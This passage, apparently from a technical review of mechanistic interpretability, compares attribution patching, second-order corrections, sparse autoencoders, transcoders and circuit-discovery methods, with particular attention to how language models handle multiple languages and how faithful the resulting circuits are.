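The reliability score is the size of the omitted second-order term divided by the size of the attribution score. In the quadratic example, it is 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, so the omitted term is as large as the estimate. The reliability score ignores the sign of the error. With M(a) = a² and the same patch from 1 to 3, the attribution score is again 4 and the reliability score again 1, but the true effect is 8. A reliability score of 1 can therefore mean that the component has no effect, or that its effect is twice the attribution score.

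On 3,600 scores for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a small research model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all scores, and only 36% of the flagged scores had an error that large. The flags were far more reliable when the patch changed the component's output more or had a larger true effect.

### Adding the second-order term

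The correction itself simply adds back the term that attribution patching dropped:

corrected score = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For an output of 4,096 numbers, the full Hessian would have nearly 17 million entries, but the formula needs only its product with δ. The experimenter takes the dot product of the gradient with δ, which is a single number, and differentiates it. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and its dot product with δ gives the missing term. Each component needs its own calculation because the correction must be for a patch to that component alone.

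When δ is large, the curvature can change over the course of the patch, and the correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each one. In theory the remaining error shrinks with the square of K, so five steps should reduce it about 25-fold.

They tested both versions on 14 combinations of model and task, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They mainly report the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In this selection of their results, "names" means indirect object identification and "facts" means factual recall.

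| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. For the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only slightly below the uncorrected figure. Errors on factual recall stayed large with every method. Averaging the gradient at ten points along each head's own path left an error of 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. This average must converge on the true effect with enough points, so such a large error after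 ten suggests that the measure changes abruptly somewhere along the path, or that the estimate and the patching run differ in some other way.

According to Zhang and Wang, this path averaging takes about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion parameters, while the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. By their count, the five-step correction needs as many backward passes per head as averaging over ten points, yet they report the five-step correction for Llama and omit the averaging as infeasible. The saving in compute is therefore clear for the one-step correction but much less clear for the five-step correction.

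Language experiments may be a harder case than any of these tests, which changed a name or a single token in an English prompt. Switching the whole prompt from English to French changes nearly every token. If that makes δ larger, the result from Pythia is a reason to distrust a one-step correction. Pairs that change only a pronoun within one language are closer to what Zhang and Wang tested. Zhang and Wang leave meaningful changes to several tokens for future work.

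### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend combining these tools. The experimenter screens every component with attribution patching, then corrects only those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold. For names in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with a reported 28% of the compute.

That saving is small if the reliability score is computed exactly for every component and the fix is the one-step correction. The numerator of the score is the same second-order term that the correction adds, so computing it already does nearly all the work of correcting the components. Flagging makes more sense when the fix takes more compute, such as the multi-step correction or a real patching run.

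In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names, and real patching ranks it 7th. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, which would have excluded it from a 20-head circuit. The procedure flagged the head because of its reliability score of 1.32, and the correction raised it to 12th. The gain for the whole circuit was small because attribution patching had already found 95% of the 20 heads. The correction matters most for components near the cut-off, where small errors can change which ones are included.

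Real patching on a sample of components can also be used to correct the scores of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample spread across high and low scores, then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked score. If the errors in the sample were −2, −1, −1, 0 and +5, every unchecked score would drop by 1. Guided-AP uses the rest of its patching budget on the components with the largest scores.

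This lowered the average error on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, using 256 real patches per layer, compared with using the same number of patches on only the neurons with the largest scores. The approach needs no second derivatives, so a large δ is less of a problem.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang also found that the scores for the same components tend to be wrong in the same way from one prompt to the next, so averaging over 50 prompts won't necessarily cancel the errors. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. On factual completion in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

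They project that such corrections save more compute than they require after a few thousand prompts. For a study with 50 prompts per contrast, patching a shortlist of heads directly would be better. A study of many languages could reach a few thousand prompts in total, but the correction would save compute only if the same one worked for all the languages. The experiments reused corrections only within a task, so it is unknown whether errors measured on French prompts predict errors on Hindi prompts.

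### How the methods compare on a benchmark

The purpose of scoring components is to find a good circuit, but more accurate scores don't necessarily lead to a better circuit, or vice versa. GIM, a gradient method designed to produce more faithful circuits, estimated the effects of individual heads significantly less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them.

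The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits by keeping a method's top-ranked components or edges intact and giving the rest of the model its values from the other prompt. It repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and records how much of the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits remains. The score, called CPR, is the area under the curve of these results plotted against circuit size. MIB covers 12 combinations of four models with tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but none of the tasks requires a choice between languages.

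The leading entry, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns a ranking of components by training on the test's objective instead of estimating patching effects. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size and uses the current scores to decide how much of each component to keep. It replaces the rest with values from the other prompt, then adjusts the scores so that more of the original behaviour survives. Because the size varies, the same scores have to work for both small and large circuits.

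The method's edge version scored 5.6 on MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also report significantly better results than every baseline in their own comparison on the public test set. They tuned and re-ran the competing methods themselves, including integrated gradients and GIM, which makes the comparison more uniform but means that the winning method's inventors also chose the settings for the other methods. The leaderboard result doesn't depend on those choices.

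The full model's logit difference counts as a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, these circuits favour the right answer by more than five times the full model's margin. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce that margin. A circuit for French with such a score would prefer French far more strongly than the model does, which is a reason to doubt that it describes how the model behaves.

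Arora and colleagues point out that CPR depends mostly on large circuits. A random ranking of components scores about 0.25 from circuits that contain at least half the model. They propose a second metric, compactness, which measures how often a circuit still favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On compactness, the standard version of their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. The leaderboard gap therefore overstates its advantage for anyone who wants a small circuit.

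Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in largely the same way and differed mainly in how they ranked MLP blocks. If the same holds for multilingual tasks, the choice of method matters less when scoring only heads than when also identifying which MLP blocks produce the French word.

Spectral circuit analysis ranks components without a corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. They average the gradients over the paraphrases, then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the gradients within each layer's attention heads or MLP block. A head scores high if it has a large share of those directions and the gradients in its layer consistently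 point the same way.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested their method on 12 English tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They ranked the heads, replaced the outputs of the top ones with corrupted outputs and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. This test differs from MIB's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The method matched or beat EAP and EAP-IG, again with baselines they ran themselves.

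Ranking components without a second prompt could help where a matched pair is hard to write, as with tense in Chinese. But the loss in these tests still compared right answers with wrong ones, and Chinese has no wrong tense form to use as the wrong answer. Paraphrases also hold constant the information that a matched pair would vary, so if every paraphrase is in French and asks for an antonym, the shared directions can reflect the language, the task or both.

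### Errors that a better estimate can't remove

Even if a gradient method reproduced every patching effect exactly, its scores would still measure the effect of only one patch at a time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang caution that accurate scores for single patches don't make a circuit faithful when the experimenter intervenes on many components together.

Adding the scores of separate components misses interactions between them, as the two routes behind Chinese answers in Qwen3-VL-8B show. Zeroing the heads in either route alone switched no answers to English, but zeroing both groups switched most of them. Even perfect estimates of each group's effect would add up to a prediction of no switch. The Hessian-vector correction doesn't fix this, because it includes only the curvature along each component's own change and leaves out the interactions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these could involve any of 705,078 pairs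 of components, as well as larger groups.

Flaws in the pair or measure also carry over into the score. For the diagonal patch in the antonym grid, an attribution score that matched the patching effect exactly would be 8 for "blanc" minus "cold", even though the head had changed only the language. Likewise, a head that only passes on an earlier choice of language still gets credit for its full patching effect. Running the real patch to check the estimate would reproduce both scores, so the experimenter has to change the patch or the measure instead.

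## Attribution to features and signals inside components

An attention head has the same weights in every language, but its output depends on its input, so it can get the same attribution score in two languages for different reasons. An experimenter could check for this by patching one head's output between "I" and "you" prompts, first in Spanish and then in German, and dividing each score among the signals that changed in the output.

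| Part of the change in the head's output | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| The subject is "you", in any language | 1 | 1 |
| The Spanish ending "-es" comes next | 2 | 0 |
| The German ending "-st" comes next | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unidentified | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whole head | 3 | 3 |

A comparison of whole heads would count this head as fully shared, although only a third of its score comes from what the two languages have in common.

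Neurons are smaller units than heads, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) mention a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They instead look for directions in a model's activations that each correspond to one thing.

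### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is called a feature. The encoder looks at the vector and gives every feature an activation, which is zero for most of them. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training penalises both the difference between this sum and the original vector and the use of too many features at once. The result is

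x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε

where x is the original vector, b is a constant vector, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce.

Because this is a sum, an attribution score splits in the same way. If f′ and ε′ are the values on the other prompt of the pair, and g is the gradient as before, then

g · δ = Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)(g · vᵢ) + g · (ε′ − ε)

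Each row of the table above corresponds to one term of this formula, and the "unidentified" row is the error term.

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A label such as "plural noun" therefore summarises when the feature activates, not what later components do with it.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the same layer's activations, summed over the sentence. They then used a gradient method to find the 32 features that most affected each probe's output.

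For the same concept, these lists overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so it doesn't seem to require training on a balanced set of languages.

To test whether the probes depended on the shared features, the group ablated every feature listed for at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which the group describes as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. This comparison somewhat favours the widely shared features, because the group chose that quarter partly by how strongly each feature affected the probes.

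A more serious limitation is that the ablation measured effects on the probes, not on the model's output. A probe can use information that the model does not use when generating text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the text.

Brinkmann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on translation between English, French, German and Turkish. They set one feature at a time to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for it, and left the reconstruction error unchanged. Changing a single feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and rarely disturbed the other concepts, but for some concepts one feature wasn't enough. The group also had to tune the multiple for each concept and language, and some settings produced nonsense.

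This is better evidence that the features matter to the model, although the group scored most of it by feeding the translations back into the model and reading the same probes. It shows that a shared direction can change grammar in several languages, but not whether the model normally uses that direction at its usual strength.

### From transcoders to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the model. Tracing a computation also requires knowing how features in one layer produce features in the next, and the MLP blocks in between are nonlinear. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the vector that the block writes, again using only a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each. The prediction for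 layer L is

m̂_L = b_L + Σ zᵢ wᵢ→L, summed over all features i in layers up to L

where zᵢ is the feature's activation and wᵢ→L is what it writes at layer L. This shortens the trace, because information that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature rather than ten.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used such a transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to build a replacement model, in which the transcoder stands in for the MLP blocks. They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

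1. Run the original model and record where each head attends, along with the number by which each normalisation step divides.
2. Substitute the transcoder's output for that of each MLP block. At every token and layer, add an error node containing whatever the transcoder missed, so that the replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors fixed. The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and token embeddings.
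4. Score each edge by the size of that contribution. This is the source feature's activation, multiplied by how strongly the vectors it writes push on the target feature once they have passed through the fixed attention patterns.
5. Keep the nodes and edges that account for most of the effect on the answer's logit.

An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes these graphs and lets the user set features to chosen values.

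Error nodes have scores but no labels or incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show the origin of anything that passes through them. If the transcoder reconstructs English better than Arabic, more of the Arabic computation ends up in error nodes, and a mechanism specific to Arabic could be missing from the graph. The remaining features would then make the computation look more widely shared across languages than it is. The training text affects how well the transcoder reconstructs each language. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on mostly English text, then checked that the reconstructions also worked for other languages.

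### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues used balanced text for their transcoders in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first posted in November 2025. They also trained the language models themselves, which let them vary the mix of languages directly. Four models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. Four others had 4 layers and learned from simple stories. All eight used the same tokeniser, trained on equal amounts of each language.

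For each feature, the group counted the text sequences in each language on which it was active, and turned the counts into shares p₁ to p₅. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

With natural logarithms, a feature active only in French scores 0, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1.61, the maximum. A feature can strongly favour one language and still score high. For example, one active on 60 English sequences and 10 in each other language scores 1.23, about three-quarters of the maximum. A high score also doesn't show whether a feature represents the concept "opposite" or just responds to commas.

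In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The 4-layer models showed no such pattern. Attribution graphs for prompts about seasons, weekdays and antonyms looked similar, with shared clusters of features in the middle layers. For small grammatical words such as prepositions, most of the graph stayed specific to one language.

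In the late layers, the group found a few features that were each active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. They were mostly inactive at the start of a sequence, where the text could still be French, English or German. The dominant training language had fewer of them, which fits the tendency to default to English described earlier.

The abstract of the first version claims that intervening on these features can suppress one language and substitute another, but the results are more modest. The group zeroed the late features for one language and added those for another, taking the new values from a translated prompt. This substantially raised the ranking of the right word in the new language, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching for values that worked. Like the language heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, these features may only pass on a choice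 made in earlier layers.

The graphs also suggested why a model succeeds in English and fails in other languages. Given "The opposite of 'men' is" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English failed, and its graph lacked a "men and women" cluster that appeared in most of the other languages. The group attributes such failures to competition with a second cluster, which copies "men" from the prompt. Strengthening the first cluster and weakening the second produced the right answer. However, the group built the clusters by hand from feature labels and tried strengths up to 30 in each direction until the answer changed. The result shows that adjusting the clusters can correct the answer, but not that the missing cluster caused the error.

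### A shared space or a pivot language

In machine translation, a pivot is an intermediate language, such as English when a system translates Arabic into English and then into French. Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the middle layers of English-dominated models predict English words before words of the target language, which suggests that English serves as a pivot inside these models.

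The first version of the study by Harrasse and colleagues claims "strong evidence for pivot language representations", but uses the term differently, to mean a representation common to all five languages. The paper presents this shared representation as a challenge to the idea that models think in English. The February 2026 revision drops "pivot language" from the abstract but keeps it in the introduction and one heading. Its added analyses refer to a "shared multilingual space".

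The newer wording fits the evidence better, because entropy measures whether the same features are active in several languages, not whether those features form a language that the model translates into and out of. The revision also tests the role of English with a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English. Entropy rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space can form without English. English could still have a special role in a model trained on 90% English text.

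The first version tested this possibility by comparing the direction each feature writes with the output vectors for the correct answer and its English equivalent. Averaged over languages, neither word was consistently closer. This counts against a hidden English answer in these small models, though the models Wendler and colleagues studied were much larger.

Another added analysis reports that, in the balanced model, 77% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, rising to 84% in the model trained on 90% English. The group interprets this as convergence towards English. These figures can't follow from the paper's definition, under which a feature is specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of those sequences were in each language,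 with none in the other three. The overlap should therefore be close to zero, and the percentages can't be used as evidence for either view until the group explains how it calculated them.

### The opposite of "small" in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. In one case, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic's summary, the same core features for smallness and for oppositeness activate across the languages.

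A graph of this kind suggests that three parts can vary separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. If they are separate, replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" should produce the opposite of "hot", still in the language of the question. A blogger who reviewed *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes interventions on all three parts, swapping antonym for synonym, "small" for "hot", and one language for another, and judges that they worked well.

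These swaps extend the earlier antonym grid, in which the language and adjective varied but the task was always to give an opposite. They are also more informative than finding features active in several languages, because a feature could be active in every language without affecting the answer. The same review mentions that an intervention could need about four times a feature's activation, possibly because the chosen features carry only part of the information and the rest of the model still favours the original answer.

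The review also notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku had more language-independent features than smaller models. If this trend is general, results from the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained may underestimate the sharing between languages in larger models.

### Signals that direct attention

Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, as RelP does, so they can't explain why a head attends to "French" in a prompt such as "Answer in French: the opposite of hot is".

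Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace what directs a head's attention with a method called ACC++. A head's attention from one token to another depends on a score computed from the two tokens' residual streams, x_d for the token that attends and x_s for the token it attends to. The head's weights combine into a single matrix, and singular value decomposition splits that matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ:

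score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

A pair of directions raises the score when one token has a large component along uₖ and the other a matching component along vₖ. Because each residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, ACC++ can treat every combination of one earlier component and one direction as a candidate signal. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention, then removes the largest contributors until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the attention heads that produced them. The method uses a single forward pass, with no corrupted prompt or replacement model.

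Franco and colleagues first applied the method to English indirect object identification in GPT-2. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name to the output when the names come in either order. When the recipient is named second in the opening pair, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item. When the recipient is named first, head 9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. So the same head can receive different signals even within one language.

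They then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The four languages used many of the same components, as *The Same but Different* had found for English and Chinese. To compare signals too, they measured the distance between each pair of prompts by how many edge-direction combinations their circuits shared. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names, whatever the language, and then by language within each order. The components therefore carry some signals that all four languages use and others that only some of them use.

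Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most. Across the six language pairs, the distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with syntactic distance and at 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. Results for Gemma 2 2B were similar. Franco and colleagues call this suggestive. Caution is justified because three of the pairs compare English with a Romance language and the other three compare two Romance languages, so a single difference between English and the rest could produce much of the correlation.

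Signals with different directions can also have the same function. The model could represent a repeated name along one direction in English and another in Spanish, and these would count as different signals under the distance measure. Descriptions of the signals could help show whether they share a function, but on English prompts only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% of those in Gemma 2 2B passed the group's test for having a meaningful description. Another language model wrote and judged the descriptions.

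### Testing a graph in the original model

Some of what an attribution graph shows results from how researchers build it. Harrasse and colleagues report that late language features linearly read out language identity from the first layers. But researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation when they build the graph, which makes every edge linear even if the original model's computation is not.

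An attribution graph can also show a path that is shorter than the model's real computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still predicted the right output. The usual penalty for using too many features encouraged this shortcut. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. A graph with direct edges from the words of a French prompt to a late French feature could therefore omit the middle layer where the model selects French.

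Checking this requires changing a feature in the original model. To test an edge, an experimenter can run an English prompt and set the source feature to its value on the matching French prompt by adding (f′ − f)v to the residual stream. A cross-layer feature needs one addition in each layer it writes to. The original MLP blocks stay in place, and the later heads recompute their attention patterns. If the edge is real, the target feature should change by roughly the amount the graph predicts. If the path runs through a hidden middle step, preventing the middle layers from changing should stop the effect.

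The same run also tests whether a feature's label is correct. In the antonym grid, moving a feature labelled "French output" to its French value should raise the language measure and leave the content measure unchanged. A feature labelled "opposite" needs a different contrast, because its values should be similar in English and French. The experimenter could set it to its value on a prompt asking for a synonym, then check that the answer changes accordingly in both languages. Every change should stay within the feature's normal range, so that the result reflects the model's ordinary behaviour.

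## Turning scores into a circuit and testing whether it repeats

A scoring method gives every component or edge a number, and the experimenter then makes several choices to decide which components or edges belong in the circuit. Even with the same choices, a new sample of prompts can produce a different circuit.

### From a ranked list to a subgraph

In the antonym example, an edge with a positive score raises the preference for "grand" over "large", and an edge with a negative score lowers it. Ranking by signed score keeps only the edges that raise this preference, so the circuit may prefer "grand" more strongly than the full model does. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value because a signed ranking discards components with a large negative effect.

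The MIB benchmark uses both rankings. Its CPR metric is higher when a circuit favours the right answer, so it uses signed scores. Another metric, CMD, uses absolute scores and measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's in either direction. The absolute ranking suits a claim about how a model chooses French, since heads that push towards English are part of that choice.

The sign of an edge's score can be unreliable. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts for the same task. In GPT-2, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others, and in a small Qwen model 6.5% did. Keeping only edges with a consistent sign raised CPR on validation prompts in all six combinations of model and task, but made CMD worse in four. The filter therefore tends to produce circuits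 that perform better but do not always match the model more closely.

The selected edges must also form connected paths from the input to the logits. Taking the top-ranked edges can leave gaps, so Hanna and colleagues work backwards from the logits. They repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, then remove any component left without an input or an output. Nikankin and colleagues instead searched exactly for the connected subgraph with the highest total score. This raised the total considerably but barely improved faithfulness, which suggests that the scores are a poor measure of which edges the circuit requires.

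ACDC builds a circuit without ranking edges. It removes one edge at a time from the full model, measures the output again, and leaves the edge out if the change is below a threshold. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared ACDC with top-ranked EAP-IG edges in Pythia models. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

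Any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to try a range of circuit sizes. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and up to 2,000 when none of these was faithful. They were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges that kept at least 85% of its performance.

### Measuring what the circuit keeps

In the faithfulness test described earlier, Hanna and colleagues leave only the circuit's edges uncorrupted. They score the result as

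faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's measure on the clean prompts, b′ is its measure on the corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's measure. This has the same form as minimal-pair recovery, with a whole circuit in place of one patched head.

In the antonym example, b is 6 on the French prompt and b′ is −5 on the English one. A circuit that gives 4 has a faithfulness of 9/11, or 0.82. Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is 1.18 for a circuit that gives 8, because that circuit favours "grand" more than the model does, and −0.09 for a circuit that gives −6.

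The formula becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, as it might in a language it handles badly. If b is 0.3 and b′ is −0.2, a circuit that overshoots by 1 logit scores 3, while the same error in the French example gives 1.09. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an extreme case in GPT-2 Small. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score of 1 by 0.27, and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They trace such scores mainly to small denominators. A multilingual study should therefore average m, b and b′ over prompts before dividing, and report the error in logits alongside the ratio.

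The experimenter should select the circuit using one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. For verb agreement, the second set needs different verbs. Otherwise a circuit could score well because of edges that matter only for the verbs used to find it.

### Averaging over prompts can merge two mechanisms

Most methods average each edge's score over all the prompts before selecting a circuit, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) deliberately broke this assumption by mixing two tasks, then extracted one circuit from the mixture. Some prompts were addition problems, and the others listed which object was in which box and left the model to name the object in one of them. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits of 5% of the edges.

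| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture seems to account well for both tasks, but 98% of its edges come from the two separate circuits. Pooling French and Hindi prompts could likewise produce a faithful "multilingual circuit" that combines separate French and Hindi mechanisms. Extracting a circuit from each language and testing it on the other would reveal this.

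### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but excludes A's edges to head C and the logits. Edge-level evaluation passes A's clean output only to B, and C and the logits receive A's corrupted output. Source-level evaluation passes A's clean output everywhere, because A is the source of at least one selected edge.

Source-level evaluation is therefore more lenient, and a circuit can pass because of connections that nobody selected. It is a reasonable way to test claims about heads, but testing whether one head passes the choice of language to another requires edge-level evaluation.

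### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much a task's circuit changes when only the frequency of the words changes. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so there is no pattern to follow.

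They divided words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training text, with 703 words in each band and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition sampled words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three separate sets of prompts in each condition and ran ACDC on every set, producing 75 circuits.

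In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on held-out prompts. Removing a circuit's edges from the full model left at most one correct answer in 225. The group then compared the circuits' edges using the Jaccard index.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
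| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit extracted from rare words and one extracted from common words typically overlap by about 0.37, but two circuits from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.39. A low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently. Frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, since the difference between same-band and cross-band overlap is statistically reliable in all five models, but most of the variation between circuits has nothing to do with frequency.

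Three further tests asked whether the structural differences affect what the circuits do:

- The group started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. These raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- They then kept every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In models above 70 million parameters, this shared core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges found in all five conditions and the full circuits.
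- Finally, they swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the answer followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from one band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization": the circuits look specialised, but nothing in their behaviour reliably matches the differences in structure.

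But whole circuits did not always transfer equally well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer words. The group attributes this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. A circuit found on common words can therefore be incomplete for rare ones, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

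A band's own edges also helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the group used zero as the replacement value, and the group treats it as an artefact of patching in corrupted values. Its disappearance is weak evidence in the three largest models, because zeroing reduced their performance almost to chance and left little to compare.

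Source-level evaluation would have hidden much of this, because it can make a set of edges that barely works by itself look nearly complete. The edges common to all five conditions gave 12% to 62% accuracy at edge level, but 51% to 99% at source level. The largest increase was 85 percentage points, in Pythia-1.4B.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the group trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers harmed copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

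In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method detects separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Separating two languages that use mostly the same heads would be harder.

The group repeated the main comparisons on English subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Edges specific to one band again transferred well, at 94% to 99%, but circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

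Both experiments treat an edge as either present or absent at every token position. Franco and colleagues found that the same edge can carry different signals for different sentence structures, but neither experiment tests whether this also happens for rare and common words.

### Variants of a task that don't transfer

Some differences between circuits do affect behaviour. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four English tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or kind of words but not the task. For example, one variant of indirect object identification has three people instead of two. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the tested variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

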